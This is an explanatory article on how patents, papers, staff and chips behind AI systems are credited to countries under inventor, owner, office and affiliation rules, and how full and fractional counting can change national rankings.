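# Assigning AI capability to countries when inventors, owners, labs and chips are spread across borders

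## What it means to credit a country with AI capability

Governments, forecasters and journalists often sort artificial intelligence by country. They speak of American models, Chinese patents or Europe's share of the world's AI chips, and they draw conclusions about trade and security from the totals. Each of these phrases depends on an attribution rule, a procedure for crediting a patent, paper, person, model or chip to a country. The choice of rule hardly matters when the people, company and machines behind a system are all in one country, but when they are spread across several, careful analysts using different rules can credit the same system to different countries.

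Plover is an invented AI model, built by a lab with its headquarters in country A and its main research office in country B. Many of the staff at that office are citizens of country C. The lab owns almost no chips. It trained Plover on chips in country D, rented from a cloud company based in country E, and it uses the same machines to serve Plover to customers. A newspaper in any of the five countries could call Plover a national achievement and cite a fact to support the claim.

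An AI lab is an organisation, now usually a company, that builds AI models. A model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, plus the software that runs them. During training, the lab's computers pass huge quantities of data through the model and adjust the weights a little each time, until the outputs are good enough. Both training and later use take compute, the processing power of specialised chips. A lab can buy the chips or rent them from a cloud company. If it rents them, its engineers send data and instructions over a network and may never see the building where the chips are. A copy of Plover's weights therefore sits on disks in D, although nobody who designed the model works there.

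A patent is a legal right to stop others from using an invention, for a limited number of years and within the territory of the office that granted it. The assignee is the person or organisation that holds this right, often the inventors' employer. If two engineers in B find a cheaper way to train models, the patent names them as inventors, but the lab in A owns it. OECD's *Indicators of the Internationalisation of Science and Technology* (2009) calls this cross-border ownership. Analysts can credit such a patent to the inventors' country, the owner's country, or the country of the patent office.

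Most people who compare countries want to know about frontier capability, the ability to build and run AI systems as strong as the best that exist at the time. A country with chips and a copy of the weights can run Plover, but to build its successor it would also need people who know how.

### Five meanings of "whose"

"Whose capability is Plover?" can mean at least five things: who has the skill to build the next system, who owns this one and profits from it, who can lawfully regulate it, who could cut it off, and who would keep it if borders closed.

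Skill belongs to people, so the first place to look for it is the research office in B. The researchers' citizenship matters little from day to day, but it would matter a good deal if B stopped renewing visas or C offered its scientists abroad enough money to come home. A has a weak claim to skill because its headquarters is staffed by lawyers and accountants, who could not train a successor model.

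Counting by ownership credits the capability to A. The lab owns the weights and collects the customers' fees, though it pays part of the money to E as rent and to B as wages. Its shareholders may live anywhere, so anyone who traces ownership has to decide where to stop. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, stops at the head office. CSET's *Country Activity Tracker (CAT)*, a database of national AI activity, counts an investment firm in San Francisco as American "even if most of its investors are Chinese". This convention is workable, but it would mislead a reader who wanted to know where the profits end up.

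Several states can have lawful authority over one system at the same time. State A can regulate the company, B the office and its employees, D the data centre, and E the cloud provider. A state may also claim authority over a company that has left, as China did with Manus in 2026. Manus, a startup that makes AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user), had its early roots in China, but a Singapore company ran it by the time the American firm Meta bought it for $2 billion. Meta said that most of the employees were in Singapore, and the startup's website already described it as part of Meta (OPB, 2026, *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus*). An analyst going by staff, head office or owner would have credited Manus to Singapore or the United States. China's planning commission nonetheless prohibited the investment on 27 April and told the parties to withdraw, in a one-line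 statement (Crellin, 2026, *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*).

Singapore did not contest this. One of its ministers, Chee Hong Tat, said in July that the home country's government decides whether a technology company may leave and relocate to Singapore, according to China Economic Review's *Singapore says China did not violate local laws when blocking Meta-Manus deal* (2026). By August, Manus had cancelled the sale and was resuming independent operations, according to CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* (2026). By "home", the minister meant the country of origin, which the five letters do not record for Plover.

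Whoever controls something a system needs and cannot quickly replace can cut that system off. For Plover that includes the cloud company in E, which could close the lab's account, and the government of D, which could shut down the data centre. It may also include a sixth country, whose firms design the chips. In November 2026 Chinese AI companies were trying to rent Nvidia-powered capacity outside China because they feared that the United States would tighten the limits on their remote use of advanced chips, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). Later that month the United States announced such a rule. The rule led Moonshot AI, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, to drop a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data centre, as reported in The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*.

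*AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, from Stanford's international studies institute (FSI), discusses countries that might use their control of minerals, cheap energy or a large market to deter others from cutting them off. A country may be able to use this leverage only once before the other side finds alternatives. The answer to "who could cut it off" therefore holds only for a particular time, which is mostly not true of "who owns it".

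Finally, suppose all five countries closed their borders to people, goods and data on the same day. D would have the chips and a copy of the weights. Its technicians could perhaps keep Plover running if they could get past any encryption and remote controls that the lab and the cloud company had put in place. B would have the engineers and possibly a second copy of the weights, but no large stock of chips to run it on. A would legally own the model but physically hold very little. C would be unable to bring back its citizens who were abroad.

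Policy writers on "sovereign AI", meaning a state's ability to govern the AI systems it relies on, make a similar separation. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) borrows a framework from Singh and Sengupta that splits sovereignty into data, compute, models and norms, and treats control over each as a matter of degree, from full domestic control to managed dependence on foreign providers. CSET likewise describes states that seek control over some layers and accept dependence in others. On that view, "A has Plover" is incomplete, because A owns Plover but rents the rest.

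### Two national totals that are both right

Economists faced the same difficulty with factories and offices, so they kept two totals. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of goods and services produced inside a country's borders, whoever produces them. Gross national product (GNP) is the value of what the country's residents and firms produce, at home or abroad. The United States used GNP as its main measure of production from 1934 until November 1991, when its Bureau of Economic Analysis switched to GDP.

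GDP replaced GNP even though nobody had shown GNP to be wrong. According to *The Changeover from GNP to GDP* (Ramey 2021), GDP suited short-term monitoring of the economy, matched the coverage of employment and productivity statistics, and allowed comparison with other countries, many of which already used it. Some of the income estimates in GNP also relied on troublesome source data. GNP remained useful for studying where income comes from and what people do with it.

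GDP and GNP measure different things, but in most large economies the two figures are close. Ireland is the often-cited exception, because foreign multinationals produce so much there. Ireland's Central Statistics Office put GDP in 2025 at €602.4 billion, about 40 per cent more than GNP, which leaves out the multinationals' profits and was €429.4 billion (*GDP grew by 8.0% in 2025 driven by multinational-dominated sectors*, 2026). The two can also move in opposite directions. In 2023, according to the Central Statistics Office, GDP fell by 3.3 per cent while GNP rose by 7.5 per cent.

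The chips that run Plover are like a foreign-owned factory in Ireland. A territorial rule credits them to D, and an ownership rule credits them to E. An official planning D's electricity supply needs the territorial figure, while someone estimating the wealth of E's technology sector needs the ownership figure. It is a mistake to use one total for every purpose, or to compare one country's territorial total with another's ownership total.

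The comparison with national accounts fails in one respect. An accountant can divide the monetary value of a factory's output between the workers' country and the owners' without losing any of it, but half of Plover's weights would be useless. If D switches off the chips, the lab in A loses the whole service, however small the share assigned to D.

### Full and fractional counting

Once an analyst has chosen which fact fixes a contributor's country, there remains the matter of items with contributors in more than one. Under full counting, every country involved in an item gets one whole credit. Under fractional counting, each item carries one credit in all, which the analyst divides among the countries:

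Country's credit = contributors in that country ÷ all contributors

CSET illustrates full counting with a paper by two French authors and one Spanish author. Here is the same paper under both methods.

| Method | France | Spain | Total credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full counting | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Fractional counting | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

The last column shows the usual objection to full counting. The countries' counts add up to more than the number of papers in the world, so a country's full count is not a share of the world total. *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015) reports both this objection and the more forgiving view that full and fractional counting measure different concepts. A full count measures how many papers a country took part in, which is one each for France and Spain, while a fractional count estimates how much the country contributed.

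Fractional credit is only an estimate of each country's contribution, because the formula treats every contributor as equal. CSET gives full credit because an outsider cannot observe how much each co-author did. Waltman and van Eck (2015) argue for dividing credit in *Field-normalized citation impact indicators and the choice of an appropriate counting method*. They consider a paper with nine authors at one organisation and one author at another. They concede that nobody can be sure how the work was split, but say a 0.9 to 0.1 division is a more reasonable guess than half each, and the same reasoning favours it over a whole credit each. Their argument seems right for estimating contributions, but full counting is still better for finding out how many projects a country has some part in.

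The choice between full and fractional counting can reverse a ranking. Suppose one country supplies one of the ten authors on each of 100 papers, while researchers in another country write 30 papers with no foreign coauthors. The first country leads 100 to 30 under full counting but trails 10 to 30 under fractional counting.

The formula for fractional credit does not determine which country a contributor belongs to. If Plover has 300 researchers, with 240 in its research office in B and 60 at its headquarters in A, then counting by workplace gives B a credit of 0.8 and A 0.2. If 150 of the researchers in B are citizens of C, and the other 150 researchers are citizens of the country they work in, then applying the same formula to the same people by citizenship gives C 0.5, B 0.3 and A 0.2. D and E get no credit either way, because the formula counts researchers and those two countries supplied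 machines.

### Attribution error and proxy error

A national total can go wrong in two ways. Attribution error means crediting an item to the wrong country for the question being asked. Proxy error means counting items that are weak evidence of frontier capability. A proxy is something easy to count that stands in for something hard to measure. The usual proxies for AI are patents and papers.

CSET's tracker shows how the first kind of mistake happens. According to its documentation from about 2022, the tracker assigned patents to countries by the office where they were filed, and CSET warned that about half of the applications filed in the United States came from overseas. Treating the American figure as a count of American-owned inventions would therefore be an attribution error, even if every patent were essential to building the strongest models.

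Perfect attribution does not remove proxy error. If Plover's lab keeps its methods secret and publishes nothing, its paper count is zero in A, B and C under any rule and either counting method. CSET's *Studying Tech Competition through Research Output* makes the general point that published research is one input to innovation, and an especially poor guide in fields dominated by companies or militaries, where publication is less common.

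Both problems appear in the same CSET analysis, which compared CSET's figures for 2018 to 2022 with those of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank. In machine learning, CSET found that researchers at American institutions had produced more of the highly cited papers, while ASPI found that researchers at Chinese institutions had. CSET gave full credit to each country, and ASPI used fractional credit weighted by author. But the two also used different collections of papers, different ways of picking out the relevant ones and different baselines for "highly cited", so the comparison cannot show how much of the disagreement came from how they assigned credit. Even if they had agreed, their results would not have shown whether the country with more highly cited papers is also better able to build a system like Plover.

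Errors from the attribution rule and errors from the proxy need separate tests. To find out how much the rule matters, an analyst keeps the set of patents, papers or chips fixed, changes only the rule for assigning them to countries, and checks whether the ranking changes. To test the proxy, the analyst keeps the rule fixed and compares the totals with where people have built the strongest systems. A ranking can pass either test and fail the other. It can also be right by luck, when a rule that gives one country too much credit offsets a proxy that undercounts it.

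## Assigning patents to countries: inventor, owner or patent office

A patent record usually contains several places, which may be in different countries. It lists each inventor's country of residence, the assignee's address and the office that handled the application. If the applicant had already filed for the same invention elsewhere, the record also lists that earlier application and its office.

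Analysts call the earliest application for an invention the priority filing, or first filing. The applicant normally has twelve months after that to apply in other countries, and all the applications form a patent family. Counting every application as a separate invention would count an invention protected in many countries many times, so careful international comparisons count first filings or families.

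The patent record gives an inventor's address but not citizenship. It also omits the inventor's employer, as Roberge (2026) points out in *Patent and Trademark Indicators for the Science and Engineering Indicators 2026*. That document is the technical manual for the patent figures in the US National Science Foundation's regular statistical report on science (hereafter "the Indicators").

### What each rule measures

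The inventor rule credits a patent to the countries where its inventors live. Of the three rules, it comes closest to showing where the work was done, and it fits well with statistics on research spending, which also cover what happens inside a country's borders. It matters most where foreign companies run many of the laboratories. *The worldwide count of priority patents* (de Rassenfosse, Dernis and colleagues, 2013) cites an estimate that foreign companies apply for more than 30 per cent of the patents that Belgian inventors produce. A count by owner would give Belgium no credit for those patents.

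The owner rule credits the country of the assignee. The assignee decides whether to license the invention, sell it or sue a competitor over it, so this rule is better for finding out which countries' companies control a technology. It is also the only rule that lets an analyst separate companies from universities and government laboratories, because patent records don't list inventors' employers. The Indicators therefore use owners for their tables by sector and inventors for most of the others. However, many assignees are subsidiaries. An analyst can credit the country of the subsidiary or that of its ultimate parent, but identifying the parent requires data on company structure that patent records don't contain.

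The office rule credits the country whose patent office first received the application or first granted the patent. CSET's tracker used the version based on filing. Every patent has an office, so this rule leaves no gaps, and it suits a study of which markets companies want to protect. As a measure of who invents, it suffers from home bias, the tendency to file in one's own country or in a large market nearby. In de Rassenfosse and colleagues' worldwide count of first filings for 2000, Canadian inventors ranked 17th per researcher, but they ranked 7th when only US patents were counted.

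### One patent under every rule

Suppose four engineers invent a cheaper way to train AI models. Two of them live in Canada, one in Britain and one in the United States. They work for a US firm, which has its Irish subsidiary hold the patent. The subsidiary files first in the United States and then in China, and the Chinese office grants the patent first.

| Rule | Canada | Britain | United States | Ireland | China | Total |
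|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventor, full count | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Inventor, fractional count | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Owner, by assignee's address | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Owner, by ultimate parent | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Office of first filing | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Office of first grant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each of the five countries gets a whole credit in at least one row. China gets the entire patent under the first-grant rule because its examiners finished first, although nobody there worked on the invention or owns it. Full and fractional counts differ only under the inventor rule here, since the patent has one owner and each version of the office rule selects one office. If the patent had two co-owners in different countries, the owner rows would also need separate full and fractional counts.

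The United States gets a whole credit in three rows, once because of a single engineer, once because of the location of a head office, and once because of a choice about where to file. A US parent is likely to choose the US office anyway, so the last two credits are hardly independent of each other. Most of the skill is outside the United States, and none of the three credits shows otherwise.

As a shortcut, some analysts use only the first inventor listed. De Rassenfosse and colleagues describe this as common but less accurate. If the engineer in Britain is listed first, Britain gets the whole patent and Canada gets nothing, even though half of the team is there.

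Under full counting in the Indicators, a patent with one Croatian and one French inventor counts once for Croatia and once for France, but only once for the European Union. The European Union's total is therefore smaller than the sum of its members' totals. Under fractional counting, the members' totals add up to the bloc's total.

### Finding the inventors

The inventor rule is hard to apply worldwide because many patent records don't give the inventor's country. The usual source is PATSTAT, a European Patent Office database whose completeness depends on what offices around the world send. In the April 2011 edition, de Rassenfosse and colleagues found no inventor's country for 58 per cent of the first filings made between 2000 and 2005. The Japanese, French and Brazilian offices had supplied almost none of this information. Dropping the incomplete records would have removed nearly all of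 Japan's patents from the comparison.

Their solution was to use the rest of the patent family. They took first filings from 52 offices, which accounted for 98.5 per cent of the world's first filings in 2005, and left out short-term, plant and design patents. For each filing they then looked for the inventors' country in these places, in this order, and stopped as soon as they found it:

1. the first filing itself;
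2. a later filing elsewhere that claims this first filing and no other;
3. other later filings in the family, which combine several first filings;
4. the assignee's country, as given in the first filing;
5. the assignee's country, as given in a later filing of the kind in step 2;
6. the assignee's country, as given in the other later filings;
7. the country of the office that received the first filing.

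Steps 4 to 6 assume that inventors usually live in the same country as the organisation that owns their patent. Step 7 assumes that an invention with no traceable filings abroad is probably the work of a local inventor who wanted protection only at home. The method uses fractional counting for filings with several inventors.

How the engineers' patent is divided among countries depends on what information is available. If the US record is complete, step 1 assigns half to Canada and a quarter each to Britain and the United States. If the inventor fields in that record are blank, step 2 can get the same split from the Chinese application. If no filing in the family lists the inventors, step 4 assigns the whole patent to Ireland. If the owner's address is missing too, step 7 assigns it all to the United States. The analyst is then applying the office rule, although the published total is still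 labelled "inventor".

For 2000 to 2005, the first filing supplied the inventors' country in about 42 per cent of cases, and later filings supplied it in about 10 per cent. The assignee's country was used in just under 2 per cent of cases and the patent office's country in the remaining 47 per cent. Japan accounts for much of that 47 per cent, since 86 per cent of the filings at its office reached step 7. The Chinese and US records were complete in more than 99 per cent of cases, so the count for those two offices was by inventors' country.

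De Rassenfosse and colleagues tested the method by comparing its results for 3,000 French applications with the French office's own data. It assigned 2,921 correctly, or 97 per cent, but they acknowledge that this is limited evidence of its accuracy, because assigning every application to France would have been right about 95 per cent of the time. Their breakdown of the errors implies that roughly 160 of the applications came from inventors abroad. The method placed 104 of these correctly, or about two-thirds.

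In a harder test, the researchers ran the method on 3,000 US applications with the inventor information hidden. Accuracy fell to 88 per cent, and the most common mistake was to credit a foreign inventor's work to the United States. The method normally has this information for US applications, so its American totals are much more accurate than this. Both tests show that the method is reliable for the totals of countries whose inventors mostly file at home, but much less reliable at identifying patents that cross borders. The researchers advise against using its later steps to study why companies move research abroad.

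The Indicators use the same order of steps on the spring 2025 edition of PATSTAT. Roberge accepts that this method can go wrong for an individual patent but judges it good enough for large totals. The main change is that the Indicators count families with at least one granted patent, whereas the original method counted applications. They also date each family by the year of its first grant, but still use the inventors to determine its country.

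### Repairing families that begin with a provisional application

In the United States and some other countries, an applicant can begin with a provisional application, which is cheap and secures an early filing date while the applicant prepares a full one. PATSTAT often records the provisional application only as a placeholder, with the office, date and document type but no names or addresses. An analyst who discards these placeholders loses the whole patent family that begins with each one.

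Roberge describes a simple repair. When a family begins with a placeholder, the team substitutes the first full application that followed it and searches for the inventors from there. According to the manual, the loss without this repair is about 15 per cent of all families, but the numbers it gives are 3 million out of 35 million, which is about 9 per cent, so one of the figures must be wrong.

Even a 9 per cent loss would matter, because it falls most heavily on the United States and some European countries, and on fields such as biotechnology and pharmaceuticals, where the great majority of recent families start with a provisional application. An uncorrected count would therefore make the United States look weaker against countries where provisional applications are rare.

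The repair can also affect other rules. Suppose the engineers' first US filing was provisional and their first full application went to China. The Chinese application would then stand in for the first filing. The result under the inventor rule wouldn't change, since the application lists the same four people. But an analyst who took the office of first filing from the repaired data would move the patent from the United States to China.

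### The choice of patents can matter as much as the rule

Even when inventors are assigned to the right countries, the result depends on which patent offices the count includes. De Rassenfosse and colleagues illustrated this with wind power, where they had evidence from outside the patent system. The table gives the average number of wind-power patents per year from 2004 to 2008, always by the inventor's country. The adjusted column scales each country's first filings by how many patents it normally produces for its research spending, with the United States as the reference.

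| Inventors in | First filings worldwide | First filings, adjusted | European Patent Office | US office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 268 | 41 | not in top ten | 7 |
| Japan | 234 | 22 | 14 | 22 |
| Germany | 172 | 58 | 85 | 57 |
| United States | 92 | 92 | 30 | 87 |

China ranks first in the raw worldwide count and fifth in the adjusted one, below Germany, the United States, Denmark and Spain. It isn't in the European top ten, although the attribution rule is the same in every column. By 2009 China had the second-largest installed wind capacity in the world and three of the ten largest turbine makers, so the worldwide count reflected a real development that the European figures missed. China's raw lead over Germany and the United States is less reliable, because a patent doesn't represent the same amount of invention everywhere. The adjustment is meant to correct for that difference.

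The clearest case is Japan, where patents filed in 2005 contained eight claims on average, compared with twenty-four in the United States. A claim is one statement of what the patent protects, so Japanese companies needed more patents to get similar protection. Counting patent families to correct for this made almost no difference. Companies often merge several Japanese filings when they apply abroad, but most first filings are not related to any other filing, so the number of families stays close to the number of filings.

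### China's share of AI patents

China leads by a wide margin when AI patents are assigned to countries by patent office. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI, uses the office of first grant. On that basis, China had 74.2 per cent of the AI patents granted worldwide in 2024, the United States 12.1 per cent, Europe 3 per cent and India 0.4 per cent. The American share was 42.8 per cent in 2015.

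In numbers, that is about 98,000 patents for China and 15,920 for the United States. (The report's text prints the American figure as 15,290, but its charts and its figure per head of population both fit the larger number.)

Whether an inventor rule would overturn this depends partly on where inventors file, which De Rassenfosse and colleagues worked out for first filings in all technologies in 2000. The figures are percentages of each country's first filings, and India's are less reliable than the rest because of gaps in the records.

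| Inventors living in | Home office | US office | European Patent Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 99.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| China | 98.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| United States | 96.9 | (home) | 0.5 |
| Canada | 54.6 | 40.6 | 0.3 |
| India | 51.3 | 34.7 | 2.6 |
| Belgium | 22.2 | 7.9 | 34.0 |
| Switzerland | 20.0 | 5.7 | 33.9 |

In 2000, home filing was nearly universal in the largest patenting countries. The office rule could still inflate China's total if its office were the first to grant a great many foreign inventions, as with the engineers' patent above. But even if 40,000 of the patents first granted in China had American inventors, China would still lead by about 58,000 to 56,000. Filing habits may have changed since 2000, but they would have to have changed a great deal to account for the gap. China's lead in the number of AI patents is therefore very unlikely to be a product of the attribution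 rule, though it may not reflect an equal lead in ability.

The office rule mainly undercounts smaller countries. The AI Index shows Switzerland with 0.21 AI patents per 100,000 inhabitants, the lowest of the fifteen countries in its chart. Among the countries covered by the same report's talent data, Switzerland ranks first in AI authors and inventors per head, at 110.5 per 100,000. Many of those people write papers without patenting anything, so the two figures need not match. But Swiss inventors made only a fifth of their first filings at home, so a count by office was bound to give Switzerland a low figure.

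Luxembourg ranks second in the world in AI patents per head, with 12.25 per 100,000 inhabitants, just behind South Korea and far ahead of the United States at 4.68. Because Luxembourg has well under a million people, this amounts to only about eighty patents. Under a first-grant rule, those are patents that Luxembourg's office granted first, wherever the inventors were. Without checking the inventors' addresses, we can't conclude from this figure that Luxembourg has many AI inventors for its population.

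The European Patent Office grants patents on behalf of many states at once, so the place of grant doesn't identify one country. In its comparison of national patent portfolios, the AI Index lists the European Patent Office and the World Intellectual Property Organization as entries beside Germany and France, although neither is a country where an inventor could live.

### Why India has two totals

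The AI Index gives India about 530 AI patents for 2024, while the Indicators, which assign patents by inventor, give it 954. The counting rules would lead one to expect the AI Index figure to be lower. According to Roberge, the Indian office takes five years on average to evaluate a patent and has a backlog of hundreds of thousands of applications. If an Indian engineer's employer files in both India and the United States, the US patent will often come first. A first-grant rule will then credit the United States, while the inventor rule will credit India regardless of which office is quicker.

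PATSTAT's records from the Indian office are mostly incomplete, which lowers any count of the patents that office granted. Counting by inventor can recover some of the missing inventions, because Indian addresses also appear on related patents abroad. Even complete records of the office's grants would be a poor guide to Indian invention, because only 9,239 of its 34,124 grants in 2023, or 27 per cent, went to Indian applicants.

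The two sources also differ in what they count as an AI patent, so the gap of 424 patents cannot all be put down to attribution. The Indicators use the classification codes that patent offices assign to each patent. For the 2026 edition, Roberge and his team had a language model compare the descriptions of nearly 250,000 codes with 47 areas of technology, some of them within AI. Analysts checked samples of the results. They also ran the model over more than 320,000 US patents granted in 2024 to find relevant codes that it had missed.

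They used codes rather than classifying each patent separately because anyone can reuse a list of codes, whereas a list of individual patents would have millions of entries and need constant updating. This loses some precision because a code can cover both AI and other inventions.

The AI Index's patent collection must be fairly broad, since wind-energy categories dominate Denmark's AI patents in it. A turbine controller that uses machine learning may be an AI patent in one source and an energy patent in the other. Isolating the effect of the assignment rule would require assigning a single collection of patents to countries twice, once by inventor and once by office of first grant.

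### Invented in one country, owned in another

Where inventor and owner totals differ, the gap is itself informative. Picci and Savorelli (2017), in *The "Inventor Balance" and the Functional Specialization in Global Inventive Activities*, made it into an indicator of whether a country mainly contributes inventors or organisations to cross-border inventions. They applied it to 16.2 million first filings from 1980 to 2009, using the method of de Rassenfosse and colleagues. The formula is

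Inventor balance = (Inv − App) ÷ (Inv + App − 2 × Both)

Here *Inv* is the country's fractional count under the inventor rule, and *App* (for "applicant") is its fractional count under the owner rule. *Both* is the part of the count that comes from patents whose inventors and owners are all in that country. Subtracting *Both* twice removes these purely domestic patents from the denominator.

Suppose that a country has 1,000 patents by inventor and 800 by owner, and that 700 are domestic on both sides. Then 300 patents have local inventors and foreign owners, and 100 have local owners and foreign inventors. The balance is (300 − 100) ÷ (300 + 100), or 0.5. A country that supplied only inventors to its cross-border patents would score +1, and one that supplied only owners would score −1. At 1/3, a country contributes twice as much through inventors as through owners. (The paper's own explanation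 of this threshold has the ratio the wrong way round.)

The table shows the results for 2000 to 2009. The electrical engineering column includes computing, along with semiconductors and telecommunications.

| Country | All technologies | Electrical engineering |
|---|---|---|
| China | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Italy | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| United Kingdom | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Canada | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| France | 0.36 | 0.08 |
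| Germany | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Japan | 0.07 | −0.09 |
| Taiwan | −0.01 | −0.10 |
| South Korea | −0.34 | −0.51 |
| Netherlands | −0.35 | −0.57 |
| United States | −0.49 | −0.43 |
| Switzerland | −0.56 | −0.37 |

China's 0.77 means that its cross-border patents had a Chinese inventor and a foreign owner nearly eight times as often as the reverse. Cross-border patents involving the United States had an American owner and a foreign inventor almost three times as often as the reverse. Foreign research laboratories help explain the Chinese figure. *The Inventor Balance and the Functional Specialization in Global Inventive Activities* (Picci and Savorelli, 2015), an earlier version of the study, quotes a report in *The Economist* that Fortune 500 companies had 98 research facilities in China and 63 in India by 2010. Counting patents by owner in that decade would have credited much of those laboratories'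 work to other countries.

China's balance had risen from 0.33 in the 1990s. Picci and Savorelli thought it might fall again as Chinese companies grew and did more research abroad. Their data stop in 2009, so the figures are not a reliable guide to the AI industry of 2026.

The evidence for the balances between pairs of countries is also stronger than the explanation for them. In the study's main model, a country's innovativeness, supply of inventors and organisations, patent protection, specialisation and culture together explained only 7.7 per cent of the variation in those balances.

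A country can have a large balance even when its totals by inventor and by owner are close, because the formula ignores domestic patents. If the country in the example had 10,000 domestic patents instead of 700, its balance would still be 0.5, but its totals would be 10,300 by inventor and 10,100 by owner, a difference of about 2 per cent. China could therefore have an extreme balance and still rank in the same place under both rules.

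The OECD publishes separate measures of the two flows. One is the share of a country's inventions that foreigners own, which is 300 out of 1,000 in the original example, or 30 per cent. The other is the share of the patents a country owns that were invented abroad, here 100 out of 800, or 12.5 per cent. Both include domestic patents in the denominator, so unlike the inventor balance they show how large each flow is relative to the national total. The Belgian estimate of more than 30 per cent measures foreign ownership of domestic inventions. The OECD also measures co-invention, meaning patents with inventors in more than one country, which would include the engineers' patent regardless of who owned it.

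### Subsidiaries and tax

Picci and Savorelli assign each applicant to the country of its own address and do not trace subsidiaries to their parents. This choice can reverse a country's balance, as the engineers' patent shows. With the Irish subsidiary as owner, the United States has a quarter of the inventor credit and none of the ownership, so its balance on this patent is +1, that of a pure supplier of inventors. If an analyst assigns the patent to the US parent instead, Inv is 0.25, App is 1 and Both is 0.25. The balance becomes −0.75 ÷ 0.75, or −1, that of a pure supplier of organisations.

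Companies sometimes make such an arrangement for tax reasons. A group can place a patent with a subsidiary in a country that taxes income from intellectual property lightly. The subsidiary then charges the rest of the group for using the invention, which shifts part of the profit to the low-tax country. This changes the patent's country under the owner rule but not under the inventor rule, because no engineer needs to move.

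The direct evidence suggests that this did not greatly distort international patent statistics, at least up to 2009. Picci and Savorelli concluded from earlier research that the effect should not be significant, partly because some laws prohibit such transfers. They cite a sample of 1,000 cross-border patents that Picci examined in 2010, in which 82.6 per cent of the multinationals had filed through their headquarters.

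That is reassuring for large countries but less so for small ones. About one multinational in six still files through some other part of the group, for tax or other reasons, and a count based on the original applicant can miss later transfers. Small countries also have few filings. In the count by de Rassenfosse and colleagues for 2000, inventors living in Ireland made 258 first filings (a figure they mark as incomplete) and inventors living in Luxembourg made 110, against 62,029 for the United States. If American companies had placed 300 of their patents with Irish subsidiaries, the US total would have fallen by about half a per cent, while Ireland's would have roughly doubled. An ownership count for a small country with low taxes on patent income is therefore hard to interpret unless the analyst also traces the assignees to their ultimate parents and gives both totals.

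## Assigning research papers to countries

A research paper has no assignee or patent office, so analysts have fewer locations to choose from than they do with a patent. A paper's record normally lists the authors and the institutions where they work, and almost every national count uses the institutions. Under this author-affiliation rule, a country gets credit for a paper if at least one author belongs to a university, company or other organisation there. Citizenship doesn't matter, so a paper by a Chinese student at Stanford counts for the United States.

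The nearest equivalent for patents is the inventor rule, but the two rules can assign the same person's work to different countries, because a patent lists an inventor's home address and a paper lists an author's employer. If an engineer lives in France and commutes to a laboratory in Geneva, their patents count for France and their papers for Switzerland.

CSET and Stanford HAI combine the affiliation rule with full counting. So does NCSES, the US government's statistics office for science, in *International collaboration, domestic collaboration, and single institution publications on AI research*. Our World in Data takes its national totals of AI papers from CSET, so its charts follow CSET's rule.

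### Whole papers and fractions of papers

Some sources also publish fractional counts. The *OpenAlex Methodological note* from the OECD's AI Policy Observatory, a public database on AI and AI policy, gives the example of a paper with four authors in the United States, one in China and one in France, which counts as 4/6 of a paper for the United States and 1/6 each for China and France.

The Nature Index, which tracks papers in selected scientific journals, reports both numbers for every country, calling the full count "Count" and the fractional one "Share". According to Nature Index's *Frequently asked questions*, a Count far above the Share indicates that a country relies heavily on outside collaborators. In the OECD's example, the full count is 1.5 times the fractional count for the United States and 6 times for France. With both figures, a reader can tell a country that leads many projects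 from one that joins many, which neither figure shows alone.

The Nature Index is less useful for AI. It covers all of science, and even after its expansion in June 2026 it tracks 177 journals and only one conference, according to *Nature Index expands to applied and social sciences* (2026). Conferences published about 24 per cent of the AI papers that Stanford HAI counted for 2024.

The choice of papers also affects the totals. Stanford HAI counts only English-language publications, whereas CSET also searches for AI papers with Chinese key phrases, so Stanford HAI's method is more likely to understate China's output. Definitions of an AI paper also differ. In *U.S. vs. China Share of AI Research Papers*, Poleg uses the same free database as Stanford HAI, OpenAlex, but relies on the database's own AI category. He finds that China's share was roughly twice the American share in 2025, compared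 with 2.4 times in Stanford HAI's figures for 2024. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) also lists China as the largest contributor, and describes a substantial rise in India. China therefore ranks first in the number of papers under several methods, though its margin varies.

### Papers without a country

The largest entry in Stanford HAI's table for 2024 is "unknown". The right-hand column below leaves the unknown papers out and recalculates the shares.

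| Authors' institutions in | Published share, % | Share where the country is known, % |
|---|---|---|
| China | 17.8 | 29.2 |
| Europe | 11.1 | 18.2 |
| India | 7.6 | 12.4 |
| United States | 7.3 | 12.0 |
| Rest of the world | 17.1 | 28.1 |
| Unknown | 39.3 | |

The published shares add up to 100 per cent, even though a paper with authors in two countries counts twice. They must therefore be shares of all the credits Stanford HAI gave out, not of all papers. If 100 papers produce 110 credits, a country that took part in 20 of the papers has 18.2 per cent of the credits. Chinese institutions therefore probably took part in somewhat more than 17.8 per cent of the papers.

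The 29 per cent figure for China is reliable only if the papers with no known country are spread across countries in the same proportions as the rest, and there are reasons to doubt that. Stanford HAI's list of causes includes missing or untidy institution names, papers signed by groups, and authors with few earlier publications. OpenAlex sometimes infers an author's institution from their other recent papers, which new researchers don't have, so countries with many new researchers would lose credits. Group signatures could leave papers from large company laboratories, many of them American, without a country. The totals don't show which effect is larger.

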